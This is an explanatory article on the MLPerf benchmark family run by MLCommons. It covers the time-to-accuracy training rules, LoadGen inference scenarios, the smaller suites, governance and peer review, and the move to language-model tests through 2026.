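# MLPerf: the MLCommons benchmarks for machine learning systems

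## Why MLPerf began in 2018 and how it times training

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks, or standard tests, that measure how fast computer systems train and run machine learning models. Training means adjusting a model's parameters on data until it performs a task well enough. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. A group of companies and universities launched MLPerf in May 2018 with only a training test, and the non-profit consortium MLCommons now runs the whole family. The training score is the number of minutes a system needs to bring a given model to a given level of quality. Most earlier benchmarks measured something else, and the reasons for the change explain most of MLPerf's rules.

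### A training job and a chip's peak speed

For this purpose, a model is a very large set of numbers. The training program repeatedly draws a small random batch of examples (a minibatch), runs them through the model, measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. A full pass through the data is an epoch, and most models need several. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1.28 million training images. With minibatches of about 4,000 images, an epoch takes about 320 updates, and a run of 64 epochs takes about 20,000.

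Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition, so companies build accelerators, chips made or adapted for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Every accelerator has a peak speed in operations per second, but training can run well below it, so comparing chips by peak speed can mislead. Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018) measured the gap in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*. Nvidia's V100 could perform 15.7 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but training ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, ran at 7.6 trillion. The V100 also had special units for lower-precision arithmetic, with a peak of 125 trillion operations a second, but one highly tuned 16-bit entry spent about 85% of its time on parts of the program that did not use them.

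Some of the loss comes from memory. Many models repeatedly replace negative numbers with zero, which takes so little arithmetic that the speed of this step depends on how fast the chip can fetch the numbers. More of the loss comes from the network when a job runs on many machines, because the accelerators have to exchange their updates. When 32 servers with eight V100s each trained a translation model, communication took 71% of every epoch, and doubling the chips' peak speed would not have shortened that time.

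### The group of 2018 and what it borrowed

Vendors published speeds before 2018, but few of the numbers were comparable. *The Vision Behind MLPerf*, a December 2018 slide deck by Janapa Reddi, described the usual practice as measuring throughput (work completed per second) on one model, with synthetic data, and ignoring accuracy. Everyone reported results for "ResNet-50", but *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), the paper that sets out the test's design, identified at least five variants of that model. The trade publication SiliconANGLE (2018) also wrote that the industry had lacked reliable, vendor-neutral benchmarks.

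Four teams, at Baidu, Google, Harvard and Stanford, had already tried separately to fill it, and by Janapa Reddi's account MLPerf began when they combined the best parts of their work. *AI Gets New Benchmark* (Merritt, 2018) reported the launch on 2 May. The launch announcement, now on the MLCommons website, lists the supporters as AMD, Baidu, Google, Intel, the start-ups SambaNova and Wave Computing, and researchers from Harvard, Stanford, Berkeley, Minnesota and Toronto. SIGARCH's *MLPerf*, a call for entries addressed to computer architects, adds the chip company Cerebras. Nvidia is on neither list, though it had joined by the end of the year and entered the first round.

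The organisers asked for results by 31 July, but submissions came in the autumn. The group published the first results, version 0.5, on 12 December 2018, the same day that Google's cloud infrastructure chief, Hölzle (2018), posted *MLPerf benchmark establishes that Google Cloud offers the most accessible scale*. By then more than thirty companies backed the effort. MLCommons records that the group labelled the release an "alpha".

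Two older consortia served as models for MLPerf. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) has tested general-purpose computers since the late 1980s, and the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) does the same for databases. In the launch announcement, the founders noted that processor performance rose 1.6 times a year for fifteen years after SPEC appeared, and hoped for similar gains after MLPerf. Janapa Reddi was more careful, writing in a set of slides that SPEC "coincides with (caused?)" the golden age of microprocessors. Chip makers had plenty of other reasons to build faster processors. It is easier to defend the slides' other claims, that SPEC settled arguments between sellers and stayed useful only because its members kept revising it.

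The founders based MLPerf's measure, the time taken to train a model to a fixed accuracy, on DAWNBench, a Stanford competition that ran from November 2017 to April 2018. The best time for training an image classifier on ImageNet fell below 30 minutes and later, with rolling entries, below three. Entrants could change almost anything, including the model and the size of the images at each stage of training, so a fast time could reflect a clever training method as much as a fast machine. Throughput benchmarks of the period, such as Harvard's Fathom, covered many kinds of model but took no account of accuracy. MLPerf combined Fathom's variety of models with DAWNBench's accuracy target and added tighter rules for training.

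### Why throughput misleads

The time to train a model is the number of epochs multiplied by the time per epoch. Throughput determines only the time per epoch. Mattson and colleagues give several reasons why a benchmark cannot assume that the number of epochs, or even the final quality, is constant.

Some changes make training faster but the model worse. For instance, storing numbers in fewer bits speeds up the arithmetic but can lower the model's final accuracy. The loss may appear only after tens of epochs, so a short speed test would score the change as an improvement.

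Scale is a subtler problem. To keep hundreds of accelerators busy, engineers give each update a larger minibatch, and a larger minibatch usually means that the model needs more passes over the data. ResNet-50 took about 64 epochs to reach its v0.5 target with minibatches of 4,000 images (4K) and more than 80 with 16,000 (16K), roughly 30% more computation for the same result. The extra work can still be worth it, because the larger system gets through each epoch so much faster, but throughput overstates the gain. Coleman and colleagues compared official MLPerf entries on one server and on many:

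| Model | Servers | Epochs needed | Gain in throughput | Gain in time to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (translation) | 1 → 24 | 2 → 6 | 10.9× | 3.6× |
| GNMT (translation) | 1 → 32 | 3 → 5 | 10.9× | 6.5× |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 1 → 80 | 63 → 82 | 28.2× | 21.6× |

The Transformer needed three times as many epochs, and 10.9 divided by 3 is 3.6, so the epochs account for the whole difference. By throughput alone, the two translation systems would appear to scale equally well.

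Two runs with identical settings can also need different numbers of epochs by chance. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, and the order in which a machine adds rounded numbers changes the sum very slightly. Mattson and colleagues saw considerable variation for MiniGo, a model that learns the board game Go, even when they fixed the random seed, the number that is supposed to make a program's random choices repeatable.

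Time to train deals with the first two problems, because a model ruined by a change never reaches the target, and any extra epochs add to the measured time. It makes the third problem worse, since a whole run has to finish and every run is a little different. It also costs far more than a short throughput test. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2020) called it the "least bad choice" in the slides for a conference talk on their paper, *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, and that seems about right.

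### The quality target and the clock

Each test in the suite pairs a data set and a model with a quality target, the score that the model must reach for a result to count. These were the seven tests of version 0.5:

| Task | Model | Data set | Quality target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | ResNet-50 v1.5 | ImageNet | 74.9% accuracy |
| Object detection, light | SSD-ResNet-34 | COCO 2017 | 21.2 mAP |
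| Object detection and outlining, heavy | Mask R-CNN | COCO 2017 | 37.7 (boxes) and 33.9 (outlines) AP |
| Translation, recurrent model | GNMT | WMT16 English–German | 21.8 BLEU |
| Translation, non-recurrent model | Transformer | WMT17 English–German | 25.0 BLEU |
| Recommendation | NCF | MovieLens-20M | 0.635 HR@10 |
| Reinforcement learning | MiniGo | Go on a 9×9 board | 40.0% of professional moves predicted |

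AP and mAP measure how well the model detects and locates objects. BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a human translation. HR@10 is the share of cases where the right item appears among the model's top ten suggestions.

Mattson and colleagues set the targets near the best published scores for each model, and sometimes slightly below, so that legitimate runs would reach them reliably. A much lower target would have required less training, but it would also have allowed shortcuts whose harm shows up late, and it would have ended the timing early in training, when accuracy varies most from run to run.

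Engineers who tune a system for months against the same validation data (the held-out examples used to check quality) might, deliberately or not, end up with a model that does well only on those examples. Coleman and colleagues tested for this by collecting and labelling 2,864 new photographs from Flickr. A ResNet-50 from an optimised MLPerf entry classified 77.6% of them correctly, against 77.4% for a standard pre-trained version. The translation models also performed well on new text. Optimising for speed had therefore not caused hidden overfitting, at least in those early entries.

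With three exclusions, MLPerf times training from when the system first touches any training or validation data until the model reaches the target on the validation data.

- **Starting up the system.** Administrators of large clusters may run diagnostics on every machine before a job, and the time this takes depends on their habits more than on the hardware.
- **Creating the model, up to 20 minutes.** Some software compiles the model into an efficient form first. On an industrial data set that delay hardly matters. MLPerf uses smaller public data sets, which a large system may get through in minutes, so compiling could swamp the result.
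- **Reformatting the data.** Engineers do this once and then train on the reformatted data many times. Submitters may not use it to smuggle out work that belongs to training, such as cutting several crops from each image in advance.

These exclusions are reasonable for comparing machines, but they mean a score can differ a good deal from the time a user would wait. A system that compiles for 19 minutes and then trains for two minutes gets a score of two minutes.

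### Several runs, one score

To reduce the effect of run-to-run variation, MLPerf requires each submitter (an organisation that enters results) to repeat the test, drop the fastest and slowest times, and average the rest. Suppose five runs take 10.0, 10.4, 10.5, 10.9 and 13.0 minutes. Without the 10.0 and the 13.0, the average is 10.6 minutes. The average of all five would be almost 11.0, because the 13.0-minute run raises it.

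Mattson and colleagues chose the number of runs by measuring how much their own unoptimised versions of the tests varied. Vision tests needed five runs to put 90% of entries from the same system within 5%. The other tests varied more, so the organisers used ten runs and accepted a wider band of 10%.

Almost all of this noise comes from the number of epochs a run needs. In the largest entries that Coleman and colleagues examined, the time per epoch varied by less than 3%. On 24 servers, the Transformer needed an average of 7.2 ± 2.1 epochs, and each epoch took 56.2 ± 0.4 seconds. The overall spread was below 7% of the mean for most official MLPerf entries and below 14% for nearly all; the exceptions were Transformer runs on many accelerators. A twofold lead is therefore solid evidence that one system is faster, but a lead of a few per cent is weak evidence.

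### Making the workload the same for everyone

MLPerf publishes a reference implementation of each test, a plain version that defines the model and the training procedure. Submitters rewrite it for their own system and must keep the mathematics equivalent. They cannot all use the same program, as they could in a benchmark for ordinary processors, because a program written for a GPU will not run well, or at all, on a TPU.

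Equivalence turns out to be slippery. Many training programs use momentum, a running average of past corrections that smooths the path of each parameter. Mattson and colleagues found two versions in common use. Write *g* for the current correction, *m* for the momentum, *w* for the parameter, α for the share of old momentum kept and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step:

- in the Caffe framework, *m* ← α*m* + η*g*, then *w* ← *w* − *m*;
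- in PyTorch and TensorFlow, *m* ← α*m* + *g*, then *w* ← *w* − η*m*.

The two methods give the same steps while η stays constant. But η usually changes during training, and when it does, Caffe leaves old corrections at the old rate, while the other frameworks rescale them to the new one. The effect is often tiny, but with large minibatches it can determine whether a model reaches its target.

Submitters have to be able to change some hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, because a system with a thousand chips cannot use the same minibatch size as a system with eight. But searching for good values takes a lot of computing, and a rich company could win on the search alone. To keep the comparison fair, the rules list which hyperparameters may change. For ResNet-50, submitters could change only the minibatch size and the learning rate schedule.

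MLPerf also allows hyperparameter borrowing. While submitters review one another's entries after the deadline, any of them may adopt a competitor's hyperparameters for a test, rerun it with no other change to hardware or software, and submit the better time. In the first two rounds, these settings often transferred between systems of similar size, even across CPUs, GPUs and TPUs and across different number formats. Borrowing reduces the advantage of a large tuning budget but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to find the good settings first.

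All of this applies in full to the closed division, where results must follow the reference so that readers can compare systems directly. In the open division, submitters may change the model or the training method but keep the same data set and quality metric. The founders took the idea of two divisions from an older sorting benchmark, according to the launch announcement.

Each result is also labeled as available, preview or research. Available systems are ones that a customer can buy or rent, with software that the maker supports for general use. Preview systems had to become available within 60 days or by the next round, whichever was later. The research category included prototypes and systems built from ordinary parts at a scale that nobody could yet buy. Without these labels, a company could compare a laboratory prototype with a rival's shipping product.

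MLPerf gives no overall score because the tests would have to be weighted, and a hospital training image models would weight them differently from a shop training a recommender. Submitters may also skip tests, so an average would have missing results. Coleman and colleagues found that nobody had entered an accelerator for the Go test, MiniGo, in v0.5. They also found that simulating the games was the bottleneck, although Mattson and colleagues had picked MiniGo partly because it avoids the separate simulators that take up most of the time in many similar tasks. The recommendation test was flawed because its data set was so small that it could fit entirely in memory, unlike the data of a real online shop.

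### What has changed since

MLPerf Training still measures how fast a system trains models to a target accuracy, according to *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), Nvidia's post on the v6.1 results of November 2026. None of the seven original tests remains in use. The last to be dropped was ResNet-50, which MLCommons' results page, *MLPerf Training*, lists as available up to version 4.1.

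MLPerf still discards the fastest and slowest runs, but the number of runs now depends more closely on the test. *MLPerf Training introduction*, by Dell Technologies, a regular submitter, lists the minimums for version 3.0 as 40 runs for outlining organs in medical scans and three for a large language model. Discarding two of three runs leaves a single time, so there is nothing to average. MLCommons estimates that the remaining noise is very roughly ±2.5% for image tests and ±5% for the others.

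Submitters can no longer gain from reaching the target in suspiciously few epochs, which in the closed division suggests either luck or a procedure that departs from the reference. A program now compares each entry's convergence with the reference's, and if a run converged too quickly, MLCommons scales its time up to the expected number of epochs. For example, if the reference needed 40 epochs and a submitter's system reached the target in 36, taking 9.0 minutes (invented figures again), the result would count as 10.0 minutes.

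MLPerf has come to permit lower-precision number formats. In 2018, Coleman and colleagues wrote that training in 8 bits generally failed with the methods then available. By version 3.0, according to Dell Technologies, submitters could use 8-bit and even 4-bit formats without prior approval. The quality target makes this fairly safe, because a run has no valid time if the format keeps the model from reaching the target.

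A May 2024 copy of MLPerf's submission rules gives makers of unreleased hardware, or "preview" systems, more time than before, but with a stricter requirement. They must enter the finished product by the next round or the first round after 140 days, whichever is later. If they don't, or if the product fails to match the preview result, allowing for noise, the preview result becomes invalid. If the finished system is smaller than the preview, the comparison uses time to train multiplied by the number of chips. Components entered in the research category, now called "research, development or internal", cannot be resubmitted as available until the round after next or until 221 days have passed, whichever is later.

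MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* also apply to press releases. A company that compares two results must state any difference in version, division, category or number of chips, and it may not compare an MLPerf result with a figure from outside MLPerf.

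## From one test to a family, 2019 to 2023: inference, smaller suites and MLCommons

MLPerf began with training, but far more companies were designing chips for inference. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) puts the number at over 100, compared with about 20 for training. The paper, whose first author is the Janapa Reddi of the 2018 slides, describes MLPerf Inference, which took its first entries in October 2019. Suites for phones, supercomputers and microcontrollers followed within two years, and the group launched MLCommons in December 2020.

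### How LoadGen tests a system

MLPerf supplies a trained model, and the submitter makes it run fast on its own hardware and software, the "system under test". Submitters may rewrite the code and store the model's numbers in as few as 4 bits, but in the closed division they may not retrain the model or prune parts of it. Storing numbers in fewer bits reduces accuracy, so each test sets a minimum, usually 99% of the score the reference model gets in 32-bit arithmetic. ResNet-50 classifies 76.46% of the test images correctly in 32-bit arithmetic, so an entry needs at least 75.70%. Small models designed for phones lost too much accuracy in 8 bits. For one of them, MobileNet, the organisers lowered the minimum to 98% and supplied an 8-bit version.

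LoadGen is a program that MLPerf provides and submitters may not alter. After the system loads a set of inputs into memory, which is not timed, LoadGen sends requests in a fixed pattern, records when each answer comes back and reports whether the run was valid. Every entry needs two kinds of run. In accuracy mode, the system processes the whole data set and a script grades the answers. In performance mode, LoadGen measures speed on a sample of the data and normally discards the answers.

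That split would let a submitter cheat by giving careful answers in the accuracy run and fast, sloppy ones in the performance run. One check therefore keeps a random selection of answers from the performance run and compares them with those from the accuracy run. Another looks for caching, which means storing answers and reusing them for repeated requests. Real services do this, as Google Translate does with phrases like "I love you", but the benchmark's data sets are so small that a large system could store every answer. The check compares a run that repeats inputs with one that doesn't, and a much faster time with repeats suggests caching. A third check changes the random seed that sets the order of requests, in case a submitter has tuned the system to the official seed.

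### Four patterns of requests

A phone app, a car and a website put very different demands on the same model. After surveying MLPerf's members, Reddi and colleagues settled on four scenarios:

| Scenario | How requests arrived in 2019 | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stream | One at a time, each after the last answer | Time within which 90% of answers come back | Autocomplete on a phone |
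| Multistream | Several inputs together, every 50 to 100 milliseconds | Number of inputs the system can handle each time | A car with several cameras |
| Server | One at a time, at random moments | Requests per second, with nearly all answers inside a time limit | A translation website |
| Offline | All at once | Inputs processed per second | Sorting a photo library |

Checking a rule such as "99% of answers within 15 milliseconds" requires many requests, because late answers are rare. Reddi and colleagues used the formula for choosing the size of an opinion poll, *N* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*², where *p* is the share of answers that must be on time, *m* is the margin of error, and *z* is about 2.58 for 99% confidence. They set the margin at a twentieth of the share that may be late, which reduces the formula to *N* = 400*z*²*p*/(1 − *p*). A 90% rule needs 23,886 requests, and a 99% rule needs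 262,742, or 270,336 after rounding up.

### Why a time limit lowers throughput

In the offline scenario there is always work waiting, so the system can run at full speed. In the server scenario requests arrive at random, and those that arrive close together form a queue. A run can fail even if its average response is quick, because only a small share of responses may be late. In 2019 that share was 1% in the image tests and 3% in translation.

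A textbook queue gives a feel for the cost. Suppose a system handles requests one after another and can finish μ of them a second, while λ arrive each second on average. If the handling times also vary at random, the share of requests that take longer than *t* seconds is e^(−(μ − λ)*t*). To hold that share to 1%, (μ − λ)*t* has to be at least 4.6. A system that can finish 1,000 requests a second could then accept only about 690 under a 15-millisecond limit, but about 950 under a limit of 100 milliseconds. (The figures are invented, though 15 milliseconds was the real limit for ResNet-50.)

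Batching adds to the loss, because accelerators are most efficient when they process many inputs together. Offline, the system can always fill a batch, but a server must either wait for more requests, which uses up the time limit, or run a partly empty batch.

The size of the loss depends on the model and the system, so the offline score is a poor guide to how a chip will perform behind a website. Across the systems that Reddi and colleagues compared in the first round, the loss ranged from 3% to 35% for ResNet-50 and from 39% to 55% for translation, where sentences vary in length. One system lost about half its throughput on every model they looked at. Nvidia published both scores for a 70-watt Turing GPU, which handled 5,622 images a second offline and 5,193 as a server, a loss of 8%. In translation, the same chip's score fell from 354 to 198, a loss of 44%.

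The gap remains with large language models, which produce text in small pieces called tokens. In Inference v6.0, published in April 2026, Nvidia ran the DeepSeek-R1 model on 288 GPUs in four linked racks. The system produced 2,494,310 tokens a second offline and 1,555,110 in the server scenario, 38% fewer. Both figures come from the same hardware, under entry 6.0-0076. Anyone who used the offline figure to plan a chat service would overestimate its capacity by 60%.

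These scores are comparable because they come from one entry. Nvidia's summary table for another model, GPT-OSS-120B, draws on seven different entries. That explains why it shows a higher speed in the server scenario than offline, which would look impossible in a single entry. Better software can also narrow the gap between server and offline speeds. On the same type of rack, the DeepSeek-R1 server score per GPU rose 2.8 times in six months, while the offline score rose 1.7 times.

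### The first round and what has changed

Fourteen organisations submitted more than 600 results in October 2019, and MLPerf cleared 595 of them, 166 in the closed division and 429 in the open. The fastest system was about 10,000 times as fast as the slowest. Submitters favoured the single-stream and offline scenarios, which were the easiest to run. These accounted for 118 of the closed results, compared with 33 for server and 15 for multistream.

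The round also gave a new reason to measure speed instead of calculating it from operation counts. The heavier of the two object-detection models needs 175 times as many operations per image as the lighter one, but it ran only 50 to 60 times slower on ten systems.

Multistream has changed the most since then. Under its original rules, a single run took between 2.5 and 7 hours. LoadGen now sends eight inputs together and waits for the answers before sending the next eight, a change that MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* dates to version 2.0. The score is now the time within which 99% of these requests finish, so lower is better, the reverse of the original scoring.

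The server scenario originally required five runs, of which the worst counted, and now requires one. The minimum length of a run has gone up from one minute to ten, but MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* also allow early stopping, a statistical rule that lets every scenario except offline finish in about ten minutes. Because language models' answers differ so much in length, the test with the Llama 2 70B model allows two seconds until the first token and 200 milliseconds for each later one, instead of setting a single limit for the whole answer. Some language models also have an "interactive" scenario with tighter limits. A network division, added for data centres, puts LoadGen on a separate machine so that requests cross a network, as they would in practice.

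### Phones, supercomputers and other suites

The rest of the family applies the same ideas to other machines, or to other parts of the machine:

| Suite | What it tests | Main measure | First results | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC | Training scientific models on supercomputers | Time to train; models trained per minute | 2020 | No working group; apparently dormant |
| Mobile | Inference on phones and laptops | Response time; throughput | 2020 | Working group listed |
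| Tiny | Inference on microcontrollers | Response time; energy | 2021 | Working group listed |
| Power | Electricity used during other MLPerf tests | Watts, or energy per request | 2021 | Working group listed |
| Storage | Supplying training data to accelerators | Samples per second, later data per second | 2023 | Working group listed |
| Client | Language models on personal computers | Time to first token; tokens per second | 2024 | Working group listed |
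| Automotive | Computers for cars | Response time | 2025 | Working group listed |

**HPC** (high-performance computing) keeps the rule of training to a quality target, but its models come from science, such as one that finds extreme weather in climate simulations. Because a supercomputer usually serves many users, submitters can also train many copies of a model side by side and report how many finish per minute. AIwire (2023) described HPC as yearly, and the last round that can be confirmed is the one in MLCommons' *New MLPerf Training and HPC Benchmark Results Showcase 49X Performance Gains* (2023), from that November. The rounds appear to have stopped. The benchmark still has a page on the MLCommons website, but the September 2026 copy of the home page, MLCommons' *Better AI for Everyone*, lists no HPC working group, and neither does a copy from November.

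**Mobile** is an app. In the main inference suite, each submitter writes most of the software, but a phone maker's customers use whatever software comes with the phone. In *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark*, Reddi, Kanter and colleagues (2020) therefore wanted results that outsiders could reproduce on phones they had bought, at ordinary temperatures and on battery power. The first version had four small models, each with a minimum accuracy set between 93% and 98% of its full-precision accuracy. Running a model through Android's general-purpose interface instead of the chip maker's own tools could reduce its speed by 10%, or make it seven times slower where the support was buggy. Between the first two rounds, six months apart, response times halved on average and in one case fell to a twelfth.

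**Tiny** covers microcontrollers, the cheap chips in sensors and household devices, which may have only a few hundred kilobytes of memory. Typical tasks are recognising a spoken keyword or detecting that a machine sounds wrong. Many of these devices run for months on a battery, so the energy used per answer can matter more than speed. *Challenges and Directions in ML System Performance* (Kanter, 2021) gives the power range of the whole MLPerf family as microwatts to megawatts.

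**Power** measurement is an optional addition to other tests. It was introduced in its present form with Inference v1.0 in April 2021, when more than 850 of the 1,994 published results included it (Kanter, 2021, *Congratulations!!! MLPerf Inference v1.0 results are live*). Version 2.1 had 2,400 power measurements alongside 5,300 performance results (Russell, 2022, *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference; Intel’s Sapphire Rapids Makes an Appearance*). A meter at the wall socket measures the power drawn by the whole system, including fans and processors, which is the right figure for calculating an electricity bill but can't isolate the accelerator's share.

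The **Storage** benchmark initially measured training samples per second when it began in 2023. MLCommons' marketing director explained in Blocks and Files' *MLPerf storage benchmark* that storage buyers don't think in samples, so version 1.0 moved to measures they use. The **Automotive** benchmark is also meant for buyers, in this case car makers asking suppliers for quotations, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Automotive*.

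### MLCommons and its members

Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020) announced the launch of MLCommons on 3 December 2020, though Kisaco Research's *MLPerf, MLCommons, and improving benchmarking* (2020) had already called it MLPerf's new parent in July. MLCommons's founders wanted it to publish data sets and shared tools as well as benchmarks. It now also runs tests outside the MLPerf name, including AILuminate, which covers the safety of AI systems, and AlgoPerf, which covers training algorithms.

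MLCommons is a business league, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association* lists 2024 revenue of $7.82 million and expenses of $8.17 million. MLCommons has more than 125 members.

An October 2025 copy of MLCommons' *Get Involved* page lists a joining fee of $90,000 and an annual fee of the same amount for companies with at least 500 employees. For companies with 10 to 499 employees, each fee is $18,000. The page also announces an increase from June 2025, so the current fees may be higher. Academics and individuals pay nothing. Companies and academics can be general members, who can vote, but government bodies and other non-profits can join only as non-voting observers, even if they pay the full $90,000. Organisations on the US export-control lists may join but can take part only in the open projects.

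People from industry also hold senior posts at MLCommons. AI Standards Hub describes Peter Mattson, MLCommons' president and the lead author of the training paper, as a senior staff engineer at Google. In 2021 MLCommons appointed an executive of the British chip company Graphcore to its board.

### Who chooses the tests

Each test belongs to a working group, which first decides how many benchmarks it can handle in a round. Members then propose subjects to add or drop. The group tries to agree within a meeting or two and votes if it can't. It may add at most two tests. A task force builds the benchmark, and an advisory board, ideally of people who don't submit results, has to approve it before the group accepts it. The May 2024 copy of MLPerf's submission rules allows 28 weeks for this process, longer than the six months between rounds, so work on one round overlaps with work on the next.

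Most of the people who do this work are employees of companies that enter. Kanter (2026) thanked them by name in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*. Miro Hodak of AMD was one of the inference group's two co-chairs. Nvidia employees chaired or co-chaired three of the five task forces behind that round's new tests, and Meta and Dell employees chaired the other two.

### Rivals as reviewers

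Review takes about three weeks. In the first week, submitters read one another's code and file objections, each citing the offending lines and the rule they break. Every submitter must review at least one other entry. MLPerf ranks submitters by their number of results and pairs those next to each other in the ranking, so that large entrants review other large entrants. In the second week, submitters respond to the objections and a review committee rules on them. In the third, submitters fix their entries, move them to the open division or withdraw them. The committee may overlook a fault that affects performance by less than 2% if the submitter promises to correct it next time.

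Every submitter has a seat on this committee. Under the rules, it aims for "grudging consensus". If that fails, each submitting organisation gets one vote, including on its own entries. The committee explicitly works by "balance of interests" and does not try to avoid conflicts of interest. MLCommons officials vote only to break a tie, and if none of them is able and willing, a random number generator breaks it. The debates and votes are confidential.

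Some inference entries also get an audit. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* lets the auditor go beyond the listed steps to investigate anything that seems suspicious, and requires a written report.

In the first inference round, reviewers found about 40 problems among roughly 180 closed-division results, including missed accuracy floors and time limits and misread rules. MLPerf published only 166 of the results. Automatic checks caught many of the problems, so only about three engineers had to comb through the entries.

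Any MLCommons member may challenge a published result if correcting the fault would cut performance by more than 5%. At least four working-group chairs screen the complaint, and if they accept it, an investigator with no conflict of interest reports to them. MLCommons keeps a public log of results it has changed or invalidated.

### Rules for advertising

Companies enter largely for the publicity, so controlling the MLPerf trademark gives MLCommons leverage over them. Anyone may run the tests privately and publish the score, but must label it "unverified". For example, Dell Technologies' *Multinode Performance of Dell PowerEdge Servers with MLPerf Training v1.1* marks a speech-recognition result as not verified. Official scores need a footnote with the entry number, so readers can tell that Nvidia's two DeepSeek-R1 figures come from the same entry.

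MLCommons also bars submitters from calculating performance per watt from a chip's rated power, since only the measured power of the whole system counts. Companies may publish their own figures, such as speed per chip, if they explain the basis and don't present them as official. Offenders have three business days to take a claim down. After that, MLCommons can rebuke them publicly, bar them from future rounds or permanently mark their results as non-compliant.

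### Can vendors judge their own test?

The companies that sell the machines also write the test, enter it and vote on the results, which is an obvious conflict of interest. MLPerf's defence is that these companies are competitors. AMD's engineers have every reason to look for faults in Nvidia's entry, and they have skills that a neutral body might struggle to hire. The code is also published, so outsiders can check the entries too.

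This is a good answer on the accuracy of individual results, and the 2019 figures support it. But outsiders can't always inspect everything, because inference submitters may describe parts of their software in prose and rely on closed programs that customers can obtain. The balance of interests also depends on who submits. In Inference v6.0, 15 of the 24 submitters (Nvidia and 14 partners) entered systems built on Nvidia's chips. They would have a majority in any vote, though one short of the two-thirds needed to set the rules aside. Nothing suggests that they vote as a bloc, and several of them compete with each other and also sell AMD systems.

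Bias in the choice of tests is harder to catch, because checking code can't reveal that a group picked a model that suits one company's chips. In v6.0, the round for which Nvidia staff led or co-led three of the five task forces, only Nvidia's platform had results on every new model and scenario. This isn't evidence of rigging, since Nvidia has a large software team, and a company that can spare engineers to build tests can probably spare them to enter every one. Still, preventing this kind of bias depends more on the advisory boards, which are supposed to bring in people with nothing to sell, than on the review of results, which is much better documented.

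## Language models, rolling results and who takes part, 2023 to 2026

MLPerf has replaced its entire training suite since 2023, so it has mattered more who picks the tests. Its first large language models were GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, added in Training v3.0 in June 2023, and the much smaller GPT-J, added in Inference v3.1 that September. By November 2026, five of the seven training tests used language models, and MLCommons had started a second kind of inference benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, which publishes results continuously instead of twice a year.

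### How language models displaced the older tests

The training suite had seven tests in each of its last three rounds, but four of the seven changed within a year:

| Task | v5.1 (November 2025) | v6.0 (June 2026) | v6.1 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large language model | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 671B | DeepSeek-V3 671B |
| Training a smaller one | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B |
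| Fine-tuning | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B |
| Reinforcement learning | – | – | Qwen3.5 397B |
| Image generation | FLUX.1 | FLUX.1 | FLUX.1 |
| Recommendation | DLRM-DCNv2 | DLRM-DCNv2 | DLRMv4 |
| Object detection | RetinaNet | – | – |
| Graph data | R-GAT | – | – |

In earlier rounds, Llama 3.1 405B had already replaced GPT-3 (v5.0), and Llama 3.1 8B had replaced BERT (v5.1).

MLCommons has explained why it added tests better than why it removed them. In its release on Training v6.0, MLCommons (2026) attributed the two new tests to the spread of mixture-of-experts models, in which a router picks a few of many sub-networks, or experts, for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 5.5%, for any one token. Shriya Rishab, a co-chair of the training group, said that all the major new generative models of the past two years worked in a similar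 way. MLCommons did not mention RetinaNet or R-GAT in the release, although it removed both in the same round.

The most likely reason is lack of room. Every test takes engineering time from its working group and the submitters, and the suite stayed at seven tests. Llama 3.1 405B had the further problem of being a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. MLCommons had described the industry as moving away from that design, and the model was gone by the next round.

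The new models also change what the test measures, because a slow network delays them more than it would a dense model that needs the same amount of arithmetic. Their experts are often on different accelerators, so the system has to send tokens to the experts and back.

MLCommons designed the GPT-OSS 20B test for organisations with as little as one eight-GPU server. To limit the computing needed, the test starts from random parameters, reuses the data of the Llama 3.1 8B test and covers only a fixed "representative sliver" of a full training run. The 2018 tests left submitters with a good model, but a time of a few minutes on this test is only for that sliver, and producing the finished model would take far longer.

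### Reinforcement learning returns

The v6.1 test on Qwen3.5 397B uses a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), according to the list of tests in the post by NVIDIA (2026) on that round. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. In the usual form of the method, answer *i* gets the weight

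*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*),

where *r* stands for the scores in the group. If one answer out of four is right and scores 1, and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

The model has to write all those answers before it can learn from them. Writing them is inference, so the test times both inference and training. Nvidia entered it with two inference programs, TensorRT-LLM and vLLM. MiniGo, the Go test of 2018, had a similar structure.

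### The inference suite follows

MLPerf Inference added its first mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral 8x7B, in v4.1. In MLCommons' *New MLPerf Inference v4.1 Benchmark Results Highlight Rapid Hardware and Software Innovations* (2024), Miro Hodak said that many key companies were "strongly embracing" the design. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, followed in v5.1.

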